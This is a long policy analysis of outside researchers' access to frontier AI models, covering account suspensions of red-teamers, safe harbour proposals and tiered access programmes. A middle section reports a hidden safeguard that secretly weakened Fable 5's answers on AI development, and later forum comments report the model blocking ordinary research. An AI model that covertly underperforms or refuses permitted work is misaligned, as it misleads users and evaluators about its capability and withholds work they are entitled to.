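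Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. The case they described publicly was that of the artist Reid Southen, who showed with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that Midjourney had what the pair called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation, and he soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. Its terms included a warning that if a user's copyright infringement cost Midjourney money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

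Researchers told the group that they often waited to see what happened to others before starting similar work. Some chose milder tests, such as attacks that produced text instead of disturbing images. Others shared sensitive findings only with close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish. Most independent testing was of Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download, or of OpenAI's models. This fits the argument that researchers were deterred from testing other models, but convenience could also explain it, since OpenAI's models were powerful, popular and easy to query automatically.

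This is first-hand evidence from people with a stake in the question. Southen is one of the paper's authors, and the observations about researchers' behaviour came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that their sample left out people who had been too worried to start, so it may understate the effect. It may also overstate it, because researchers with a grievance had more reason to join the project. The paper also noted that OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules, which may be why so many people tested its models anyway.

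### Two kinds of safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. Under one, a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would waive claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. It would also waive any terms of service that hindered the research.

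In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data, and keep a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The proposal's most important condition was that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, because otherwise a researcher who angers the company has no protection. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which matters for tests that produce illegal images.

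The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. One version would let universities or nonprofit organisations decide whose research qualifies, and each organisation would be responsible for any misuse by the people it approves. In another, researchers would register their plans in advance. If the company's filters flagged an account, staff could check whether the prompts matched the plan before suspending the account, and an impartial reviewer would hear appeals within about 30 days. Companies would also promise not to restrict research because it was against their interests.

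The proposal had some effect. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include some academic safety research after seeing an early draft, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Anthropic later began paying for reports of universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, in areas such as biological weapons. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. It called on policymakers to require safe harbours if companies would not adopt them.

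In another 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group then turned to how flaws are reported. They wanted a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accepted many kinds of flaw and protected the people who reported them, and a way to send each report to every company it concerned, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Clear procedures would help researchers who don't know what they may publish, but would do less for those who fear losing their accounts, unless the company also promised not to close them.

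### The copyright exemption request

Researchers also tried to get legal protection without the companies' agreement. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain activities from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In 2023 a petitioner asked for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, and the request grew to cover other harmful outputs. The Hacking Policy Council (HPC), which lobbies on cybersecurity law, supported it along with several academics. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) cited the open letter's many signatures as evidence that a chilling effect was likely.

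The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these requests, also backed an exemption and accepted researchers' accounts of a chilling effect. Opponents said the proposed wording was too broad and could damage the wider software market. In October 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the request, and the Librarian agreed.

The Register concluded that an exemption would not help researchers, because their difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from section 1201. In the linguist's case, an exemption would have removed one possible ground for suing her, but the company could still have closed her account. The Register did not dismiss the research as unimportant, and the Librarian said that AI safety research needed attention from Congress because copyright rulemaking was a poor way to settle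 the matter.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that the refusal has some benefit for researchers. If section 1201 doesn't apply to common testing techniques, researchers may have a good defence against companies that threaten them under it. But other techniques might still violate section 1201, and other anti-hacking laws remain a risk.

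### What companies promised by late 2026

Companies now offer more ways to report flaws, but several still ban much of the testing that would find them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The ban on unsolicited testing goes back at least to OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). OpenAI also permits research, model evaluation and benchmarking within limits, so the linguist would have to guess whether her Zulu study counts as evaluation or as unsolicited safety testing. If she guessed wrong, she would lack even a revocable permission and would be relying on OpenAI not to enforce its rules against her.

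OpenAI puts some limits on its own power. It reserves the right to withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and it lets people appeal. It can also approve otherwise banned uses for particular partners case by case, sometimes with written terms.

OpenAI also runs a bug bounty for safety problems that fall outside conventional security. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, a qualifying report must describe a reproducible flaw that an attacker could use to cause material harm, and must include clear steps for fixing it. These conditions are sensible for a programme that pays for repairs, but they might exclude a finding that safeguards are somewhat weaker in Zulu if it identifies no attacker and no obvious fix.

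In May 2026 Anthropic's bug bounty policy still gave the company "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, wording that Longpre and colleagues had criticised two years earlier. Anthropic said it would generally presume good faith if researchers followed its guidelines. The programme excluded jailbreaks and other problems with a model's answers, although Anthropic invited people to report them by email. Its safe harbour promised only that Anthropic would not take legal action, and did not mention account suspensions. Researchers needed Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone else about a vulnerability.

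Anthropic could change this policy at any time, but vulnerabilities that researchers had already disclosed would stay under the old version. Researchers had something close to a real immunity for those disclosures, since Anthropic had given up the power to change the rules that applied to them. The immunity was still weak, because Anthropic decided who qualified for it. In the Cathedral dispute, for example, the May wording would let Anthropic decide whether the startup had lost its protection through the alleged rule-breaking.

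Some of Anthropic's other programmes are broader. Its *Voluntary Commitments* mentions a bounty for finding weaknesses in the classifiers that filter its models' inputs and outputs. But a channel for reporting weaknesses doesn't by itself protect the people who use it.

In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a model safe harbour for AI research that offers a more complete legal promise. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from any terms of service that would interfere with it, and agrees not to sue researchers or report them for it. The statement defines good faith by the researcher's conduct and does not make the company the sole judge of it. However, adoption is voluntary, the promise covers only work that researchers report while the programme is active, and the statement does not explicitly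 commit companies to keeping accounts open. CyberScoop compares the framework to the Justice Department's 2022 decision not to seek criminal charges over good-faith security research. Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, but kept its own narrower terms in May.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared their terms with those of Google, xAI and DeepSeek as of November 2025. All five companies banned abuse of their platforms, which often included bypassing a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms would prohibit research into how easily people can bypass them. Google's rules were especially hard to follow because it had different terms for Gemini's API, its APIs in general and generative AI.

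Terms also change at irregular intervals and usually become stricter. A company may ban methods that a team needs for results it has already promised a funder. Davidson and colleagues proposed a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. They read the companies' documents and did not interview affected researchers, so their study shows what companies could forbid but not how often they enforced the rules.

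### What happened when Twitter and Meta withdrew access

Withdrawing access can do a lot of damage even when the company isn't reacting to anyone's findings, as it did in social media research. Academics had long used Twitter's free API to collect posts in bulk. In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access, initially giving a week's notice. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had given five months' notice and offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library, but only people at academic or nonprofit institutions could apply. That shut out most commercial newsrooms less than three months before a US presidential election.

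Facebook acted against one team when it cut off the Ad Observatory, but these closures affected everyone who had built software, datasets or research plans around the old access. Researchers could no longer extend a continuous record on the same terms, and other teams could not easily repeat the collection to check earlier work. Davidson and colleagues describe a "post-API" period in which platforms have reduced research access, started charging for it or removed it, and some no longer let researchers share data for peer review.

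Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 Ars Technica report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X, formerly Twitter, because they feared that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them. A legal safe harbour could have helped these researchers, but it would not have kept the free API open.

AI researchers have some alternatives that social media researchers lacked. The linguist could move her study to another company's chatbot or to a model with downloadable weights, and much of her method would still work. But she would be learning about a different model, and millions of people might still be using the first one. AI developers also have tighter control than social media companies in one respect. People can read many social media posts without an account, but they usually need one to use a closed model, and its answers to other users are private.

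### When a company should be able to revoke access

Some withdrawals are clearly necessary. If a thief steals the linguist's login details, the company has to block them at once, especially if they unlock a model with fewer safeguards. It must also be able to withdraw access when a researcher sells it or uses it to attack people.

These cases justify a power to stop access quickly, but they don't justify keeping it closed indefinitely without an explanation. A right to access could allow for emergencies and still protect the researcher, as in the following scheme:

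| Reason for withdrawal | What the developer could do | What the researcher would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen login details | Block them immediately | New details once the account is secure |
| Suspected breach of the terms | Suspend access during an investigation | Reasons, a deadline for the decision, and an appeal to someone outside the company |
| Proven serious misuse | End access | An appeal |
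| Retirement of a model | End access after a notice period | Time to finish experiments, and permission to keep the results |
| An unwelcome finding | Publish a rebuttal | Full access |

Withdrawals are difficult to judge when a company gives a respectable reason for doing what it wanted to do anyway. Vague terms make it easy to allege a breach, and few people who test safeguards could be sure they had never broken a rule against circumventing them. An outside reviewer hearing an appeal would therefore need access to the company's logs and the power to ask why the company had tolerated the same conduct from others.

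Another worry is that attackers will pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour judges people by their conduct, so someone who hides a flaw and exploits it gets no protection. This works well for ordinary access, which an attacker can already buy. It is less reassuring for deeper access, because judging conduct afterwards can't undo the harm if an attacker has already extracted instructions for a weapon. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from attackers would be difficult and that the trade-offs need more empirical study.

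Companies might also offer less access if they could not easily withdraw it. This is a serious drawback, particularly for experimental programmes that a company might never start if it had to run them for years. A fixed term, such as twelve months of access to one model, would reduce the problem, because the company would know what it had agreed to and a researcher could plan a study around it. Some uncertainty would remain under any of these schemes, since a claim against a developer is no help if the government orders a model withdrawn. The government did this with Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes security leaders who were alarmed by the order.

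Defenders of permission can point out that companies often tolerate criticism. Anthropic gave METR more access after METR had criticised its reports. But METR is well known, and shutting it out would attract press coverage. A company could close the linguist's account without anyone noticing, so she needs a right to reasons and an appeal more than METR does. Whether that right should come from a contract or from statute is a separate question.

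### Why a safe harbour does not supply deep access

A safe harbour stops a company from punishing people for how they use the access they have, but it does not require the company to give them any more. Longpre and colleagues recognised this and called their technical safe harbour a precondition for broader participation if companies chose to offer earlier, deeper or subsidised access.

A company could therefore keep every promise in a safe harbour and still make research harder. In early 2024, OpenAI showed API users the scores its model gave to the five most likely next words. Removing this feature for everyone would have punished nobody, but it would have stopped experiments that relied on the scores. Similarly, even if the linguist's account were secure, the safeguards in most Claude applications would still send her flagged biology questions from Fable 5.2 to an older model.

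Safe harbours help most with research that needs only queries, which includes a lot of work on jailbreaks, bias and harmful advice. Under one, the linguist could show that the safeguards fail more often in Zulu. To find out why, she might want to check whether the model represents a Zulu request as harmful but answers it anyway. She would need the model's activations for that, and a company can refuse to provide them even if it has promised never to punish her.

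## Whether access rules protect leading developers from competition

Some of the outsiders who want deep access could one day compete with the developer. A university group that studies training methods may later release a model of its own. When a developer decides who can use its strongest model, and for what, it is also deciding how much help its potential rivals get. Critics conclude that access rules can entrench the companies already in front:

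1. The strongest AI models speed up AI research.
2. Developers let their own staff use these models without the limits they place on outsiders.
3. Safety gives developers a reason to restrict outsiders, some of whom are potential rivals.
4. So developers can improve their next models faster than the restricted outsiders can, and the gap between them widens.

The argument that access rules protect leading developers doesn't depend on anyone having a bad motive. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, although the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Outside the company, only the Glasswing partners got the model in April, and the public couldn't use a model of that class until 9 June.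 The restriction was meant to prevent misuse, but it gave Anthropic's researchers about three months with a tool that most outside researchers couldn't buy.

### How large the advantage is

Suppose a developer's team works s times as fast with the restricted model as with the best model it could otherwise use, and the restriction lasts for a time T. The developer gains the equivalent of (s − 1) × T in extra research time. For a three-month restriction, that is about three weeks if s is 1.25 and three months if s is 2. A developer that temporarily restricts each new model gets this benefit each time.

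The available figures don't give a value for s, because they mostly compare today's models with no AI or with an earlier period. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, used the period up to October 2025 as its baseline. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

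Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports the company's safety tests, has a closer comparison. Anthropic asked several models to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Mythos 5 made it 69.6 times as fast on average, compared with 32.6 times for Opus 4.8, the best Claude model on general sale until then. However, the older Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.8, at 50.7 times, because Opus 4.8 tended to stop after one round of improvements. Anthropic also warns that results on this test are not real-world training speedups. So Mythos 5's advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

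The advantage a developer gains from restricting access also depends on the rival. OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own, so being shut out of Claude does them little harm. Academic groups, nonprofits and small companies lose more, unless they can buy a comparable model from another developer that doesn't restrict the same work. Access rules therefore seem more likely to protect a few leading companies from everyone else than to give one of them a lasting lead over the others.

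### The hidden limit in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its launch post described new safeguards in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. Opus 4.8 would instead answer any request these safeguards flagged, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth safeguard only in the 319-page system card, not in the launch post. It targeted "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or systems that spread training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Fable would still answer such requests, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering prompts,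 lightly fine-tuning the model, or using steering vectors, which adjust a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Both percentages are small partly because the totals include many customers who never train a language model. If the affected organisations were of average size, the limit would have applied to roughly 30% of their requests. They probably used the service more than average, which would lower that share, but a team that builds training systems could still have run into the limit often.

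Readers of the system card noticed the passage within a day. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. The sharpest critics made different complaints:

- Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible limits on cybersecurity and biology. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why AI research didn't get the same treatment, and described the hidden limit as one of several "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics".
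- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.
- Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was using the top model for its own frontier research while hindering anyone else who tried.

Goldman (2026) reports Ball's and Howard's remarks in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, and adds that the critics included AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led the company's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress.

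Anthropic gave a practical reason for hiding the limit, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that making a visible safeguard robust takes time because users can probe it, for instance by rewording a blocked request until it gets through. A hidden safeguard could target a narrower set of requests, with very few false alarms, and let Anthropic release the model sooner. Anthropic later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It announced the change on 10 June and revised the system card on 11 June.

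| | Original limit | Revised limit |
|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | A weakened answer from Fable | In Anthropic's apps, an answer from Opus 4.8; through the API, a refusal unless the customer has set up a fallback |
| What the user is told | Nothing | That the safeguard has acted, with a reason on the API |
| False alarms, as Anthropic expected them | Very few | Possibly more while it refines the classifiers |
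| Work it targets | Frontier LLM development | The same |

The change ended the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Lambert praised the speed of the reversal but said it did not fully repair trust, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. The hidden version lasted only days, so it can hardly have affected competition directly. But it showed that a developer can weaken its product for one kind of customer without telling them, and researchers now have to consider that possibility.

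### Why a hidden limit does more damage than a refusal

Suppose a researcher has an idea for filtering training data and asks Fable to build the pipeline to test it. The resulting model is no better than the old one. Either the idea doesn't work or Fable built the pipeline badly, and if the safeguard is hidden, she can't tell which. Running the experiment again won't help, because the same safeguard may spoil every run. She might abandon a good idea, or publish a negative result that is wrong. A refusal would have delayed her, but she could have written the code herself or used another model.

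The damage to evaluations is easier to calculate. Say a model without the limit would complete 60 out of 100 tasks. The limit affects 20 of the tasks and cuts the success rate on those from 60% to 30%. The evaluator will then see 54 successes. In general, if p is the true success rate, f the share of tasks affected and d the drop on those tasks, the evaluator measures

p − f × d.

If the limit is visible, the evaluator can count the affected tasks and report the other 80 separately, but if it is hidden, the evaluator knows neither f nor d. The error is also largest in tests of the ability that worried Anthropic, which is accelerating AI research. If every task involves developing language models, f could be close to 1, and the evaluator would publish a success rate of 30% instead of 60%, making the model look much less capable than it is.

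A visible limit on a model makes its test scores easier to interpret. In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable's trials had hit a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8, which probably explains Fable's lower score.

A hidden limit can also look like an ordinary fault in the model. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of this limit caused repeated reasoning failures. It launched a later version, but a customer who got poor reasoning from Fable would still have had no way of knowing why. Disclosing the limit in the system card didn't solve this problem, and it gave people whose requests had never triggered the safeguard reason to doubt their results too.

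### Anthropic's safety reason

Anthropic had warned four months earlier, in its February risk report, that even if its own models were safe, it might be helping other developers to build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". This concern is serious because, if Mythos-class models speed up AI research, selling unrestricted use of them speeds up careless developers as well as careful ones. Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a safeguard in the product also slows customers who would ignore those terms.

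The case is weaker than the one for restricting help with biological weapons, though. Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that faster AI development might reduce risk overall, which few people would say about helping someone build a biological weapon. Faster development could leave less time for safety research and regulation, but it could also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. This uncertainty is a reasonable ground for caution, but a less convincing one when the caution applies only to other people.

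After the backlash, Anthropic added a national security reason for the safeguards. A spokesperson said they would stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode the advantage of the United States and its allies in chips and the software that runs on them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The spokesperson also cited the company's ban on using Claude to build competing systems, which the company called standard across the industry. That ban applies to competitors regardless of how safe they are.

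The safety motive may be inseparable from the competitive one. Anthropic believes that much of its influence on safety depends on staying at the frontier. In the risk report, it argued that a competitive company can make safety practices cheap enough for others to copy and has more credibility when it advises governments. It also said there were limits to what it would do to preserve its position. An executive who accepts this reasoning can sincerely regard a restriction on rivals as a safety measure because it protects Anthropic's lead. In a section heading, the system card describes the original limit as one of "our competitive use safeguards", which fits a commercial motive but does not prove that the safety concern was a pretence.

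Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic has legitimate reasons, even if they are partly competitive, to keep others from building frontier models with its product, and that its serious mistake was hiding the limit. This is a fair defence of a company's right to choose what it sells, but it doesn't answer the entrenchment argument, because a restriction can widen the gap between leading developers and their competitors just as much when the reasons for it are legitimate.

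### Telling a safety restriction from a competitive one

Outsiders can't read a company's motives, but they can check whether a restriction has the shape that the stated danger would require.

One test of whether a restriction protects a company from competition is whether it also binds the company's own staff, and the limit on AI development did not. Anthropic reports using Mythos 5 extensively in its own research before release, including in a session where the model was building tools for an interpretability experiment. Whether this counts against Anthropic depends on which danger the restriction is meant to address. If the danger is careless developers, Anthropic can say that it monitors its own staff closely and can see far less of what happens at other companies. If the danger is the overall pace of AI development, the exemption makes little sense, because a leading company that speeds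 up its own research adds to that pace. Anthropic cited both dangers in the system card.

Howard proposed reversing the rule, so that the company with the top-ranked model could not use it for frontier research while everyone else could. He said that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez). But the frontier could still advance, because the second-ranked company could use the model to overtake the leader, and the third could then overtake the second. The proposal would narrow the gap between companies, but it would do so by speeding up every developer except one, which is what Anthropic says it fears.

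If the rules are meant for safety, their scope should match the danger. Anthropic kept the list of targeted work short and said the safeguards would not affect the vast majority of AI research. But the safeguard sorted requests by subject, while the danger Anthropic described depends on who is asking and what precautions they take. A university group with excellent safeguards and a reckless start-up would get the same treatment if they asked for the same pipeline. The launch post described programmes through which vetted users could get the restricted abilities in cybersecurity and biology, but no similar programme for developing language models. A programme that admitted developers with adequate safeguards, including direct competitors, would be good evidence that safety was the real criterion. It would also be awkward to run, because Anthropic would be judging its rivals' safety.

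The last check is whether outsiders can verify the restriction and the reasons for it. Users couldn't see when the original limit acted, so they couldn't verify it. The revised limit is much easier to verify because researchers can count how often it blocks them, compare the blocked requests with the stated scope, and complain about mistakes. The reasons are harder to verify. Anthropic withheld some of its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, and said it was difficult to be fully transparent about them "for competitive reasons". METR's November assessment later supported the claim that the acceleration was real, but Anthropic's redactions hid most of the best evidence. Worry about helping other developers has therefore limited public knowledge of the reasons for the restriction, as well as rivals' use of the model.

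By these standards, the cybersecurity safeguards look more like a pure safety measure. They were visible from the start, vetted defenders could get past them, and outside testers had attacked them for more than 1,000 hours before launch. The limit on AI development looks like a mixture of safety measure and protection from competition. The danger given as the reason for it is credible, but it separates Anthropic from potential competitors more than it separates careful developers from careless ones.

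### The argument that restricted access concentrates power

Howard (2023) made a broader version of this case three years before Fable, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to proposals that governments license the development of advanced models. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is to keep people away from the model itself and sell them a narrow service instead. People inside the company would still be able to fine-tune, inspect and modify the full model, and use it to build the next one faster. Howard argued that the companies would over time get further ahead of everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them.

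Howard concluded that openness was safer because, if everyone could use the most powerful models, many more people could look for threats and defend against them. He wanted regulators to control dangerous uses and require disclosure, but leave model development alone.

Howard's argument about feedback, that access to full models would help companies build better ones, was mostly a prediction in 2023. Anthropic's figures and METR's assessment now support it. His case for waiting and learning before regulating has held up less well. He cited an analysis that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%, but the faster AI research goes, the less time society has to learn from mistakes made in the open.

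The main reply to Howard is that a developer can loosen a restriction but can't take back an open release. Anthropic changed its policy on Fable within two days of the complaints. If it had published the weights and then found that they helped people make biological weapons, it could have done nothing about the copies. Howard's own essay supports this reply. He argues that controlling the spread of models is futile because they are just numbers that anyone who has them can trivially copy and give to friends for free, which also means that a mistaken release is permanent.

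Howard would answer that concentrated power may also be permanent. He warned that the effects of restrictive regulation might be impossible to undo, and if a lead in AI compounds, it becomes harder to challenge over time. But a company's lead takes time to grow, and courts, governments and competitors can act in the meantime. Publishing a model's weights leaves no comparable time to act. This difference is a good reason for caution about releasing the most dangerous models. It is a much weaker reason to restrict who can use a hosted model for AI research, because the developer keeps the weights and can block a customer who misuses the model.

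## Whether tiers favour well-connected research groups

Limits on AI research affect safety researchers as well as potential competitors. Suppose a three-person team in Lisbon wants to measure how well Claude can do AI research on its own. The team has no product and doesn't plan to build one, but its test tasks look just like the work Anthropic restricts. Anthropic could make an exception, as developers have done for other safety groups. Critics say such exceptions go mostly to groups the developers already know.

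Favouritism among researchers means that a developer admits one group and leaves out another whose project is as valuable and whose precautions are as good. It can come about in three ways:

- Personal networks: the developer's staff offer access to people they know, and the Lisbon team never hears about it.
- Fixed costs: security audits and legal advice cost a small team nearly as much as a large one. If they come to $100,000, that is 1% of a $10 million budget but a quarter of a $400,000 one.
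- Selection criteria: the developer runs an open programme, but for other kinds of work. The Lisbon team could know everyone and pass every audit and still not qualify.

Only personal networks involve favouring particular groups. Fixed costs and selection criteria can exclude the Lisbon team even if everyone at the developer is fair, and introducing the team to the right people would not remove those barriers.

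### How early access leads to more access

The evidence for personal networks comes mainly from the years before developers had formal programmes. A forum post from about 2024, *AI labs can boost external safety research*, listed the access outsiders had received. OpenAI had let a few academics, including Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang, fine-tune GPT-4, and had shown the model to a few safety researchers before release. Anthropic had given some researchers free queries, but no fine-tuning or deep access "except for Ryan". The writer evidently expected readers to know that this meant Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In a later forum discussion, a commenter recalled that OpenAI had given the base version of GPT-4, which it had not yet trained to act as an assistant, to outsiders who asked in a Slack message. This was generous, but it mainly helped people who knew whom to message.

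These accounts show that access was granted informally. Nobody recorded who had asked and been turned down, so the accounts don't show that equally good applicants were denied access.

An early advantage can grow even if developers later choose on merit. Two equally able groups might each publish three papers a year without deep access and five with it. If a developer admits one of them by chance, then each year gives access to the group with more papers, the admitted group will have 20 papers after four years and the other will have 12. A reviewer comparing their records would pick the same group again and think the choice was fair. The sociologist Robert Merton called this pattern in science the Matthew effect.

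Greenblatt's career fits the pattern but doesn't prove it. Greenblatt had employee-level access at Anthropic and later became one of the three investigators OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt may have been the best person for both jobs, but few others had been able to build a comparable record. Anthropic now wants its independent evaluators to have expertise in assessing frontier models, including how such tests go wrong. This requirement is sensible, but it is easiest to meet for people who have already tested frontier models.

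Newcomers can enter safety research through programmes such as the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds four months of mentored work and accepts people regardless of previous experience. Anthropic says that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from the fellowship. Fellows mostly use public APIs and open models, so this record suggests that researchers with money and a mentor can publish a good deal without deep access. It doesn't show how much the programme contributed, since Anthropic gives no figures for similar applicants it rejected.

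### Project Glasswing's choice of partners

The clearest case of criteria that left out safety research is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names launch partners including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

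In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model.

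These criteria suited the purpose. Partners had already found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by then, and a group that studies deception in AI models does not run infrastructure such as a power grid. The launch partners also included Google, a direct competitor, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic simply favoured organisations it was close to.

But the criteria gave safety groups no way to qualify. Cleo Nardo, who argued for wider access in *Model access for third-parties* (2026), had expected security to be the main obstacle for them. Glasswing changed Nardo's mind, because Anthropic had chosen organisations for their critical infrastructure rather than their security, so a small safety organisation would have been left out however good its security was.

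Anthropic said in June that later expansions would give priority to "safety testers", along with infrastructure providers and maintainers of open-source software. The company recognised the gap but didn't say who would count as a safety tester or how to apply.

### Which researchers can apply

By late 2026, researchers in cybersecurity and biology could apply to Anthropic for a model with fewer restrictions, but researchers studying the automation of AI research had no comparable programme.

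| Field | Where to apply | What an admitted researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cyber Verification Program | Fewer blocks on security work, on Mythos 5.2 and several other models |
| Life sciences | Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos models with safeguards adapted to professional research |
| Automation of AI research | No public programme | Whatever the researcher can negotiate |

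Anthropic lists only the cybersecurity and life sciences programmes as ways to get Mythos 5.2. Joining the life sciences programme wouldn't help the Lisbon team either. When Anthropic introduced the programme in September, it said that all safeguards unrelated to the life sciences would stay in place, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

The restrictions on AI research remain, although Anthropic no longer hides them. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, still lists frontier LLM development among the subjects the safeguards cover. Users can report requests that the safeguards block by mistake. The page mentions plans to expand access for cyberdefence and biology, but not for AI research.

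OpenAI's arrangements have a similar gap. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted use of its cyber models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. A commenter on Nardo's post knew of similar programmes for security work but knew of none that reduced the safeguards on AI research.

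A few organisations can study the automation of AI research in depth, but only by agreement with the developer. METR did so at Anthropic when it assessed research acceleration. On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become embedded assessors, with access to some internal models and training processes. The Lisbon team might be just as good at the work, but it has no way to apply for this access.

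Nathan Lambert thinks Anthropic should have created an access programme for the wider research community, which would probably benefit him. He wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that academics and nonprofit staff "have no reason to not get access". This goes too far, because a university account can be stolen and an academic can pass methods on to a company. But Lambert pointed out that Anthropic could address these risks by checking who its customers are, as it does for hackers and biologists.

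Identity checks would be harder to design for AI research than for penetration testing. A penetration tester usually has an employer and a client who has agreed to the test, but AI researchers can use the same training code for a safety experiment or a rival product. A programme could start with projects that measure a model's research ability on fixed tasks, since these don't require anyone to train a competitive model.

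### What safety groups have said about their access

Most public information about which safety groups have which access comes from informal remarks. What METR and Apollo said about Fable's safeguards on AI research, for example, came in forum comments under Nardo's post in July 2026, although METR disclosed its access to GPT‑5.6 Sol in a published evaluation. Other statements from mid-2026 also ranged from casual to official:

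| Who | What they said | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | It works with all frontier developers on tests before release, and needs deeper access | Official statement |
| A researcher on AI control | Cybersecurity safeguards had been "a huge issue", even on Opus 4.8, and Fable blocked a broader range of work | Forum comment |
| A researcher at Forethought, which studies long-term strategy for AI | Fable blocked conceptual work "reasonably often" during about five days of use | Forum comment |

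The forum comments are first-hand but casual, nobody has checked them, and they conflict. One commenter found Fable unusable for anything involving pretraining, even on toy models, while another had used about two million tokens working on small experimental models, both trained and untrained, and had not been blocked that day. The two may have worded their requests differently. One of the blocked requests came late in a long conversation, and Fable's safeguards check everything the model reads, so something earlier may have triggered the block.

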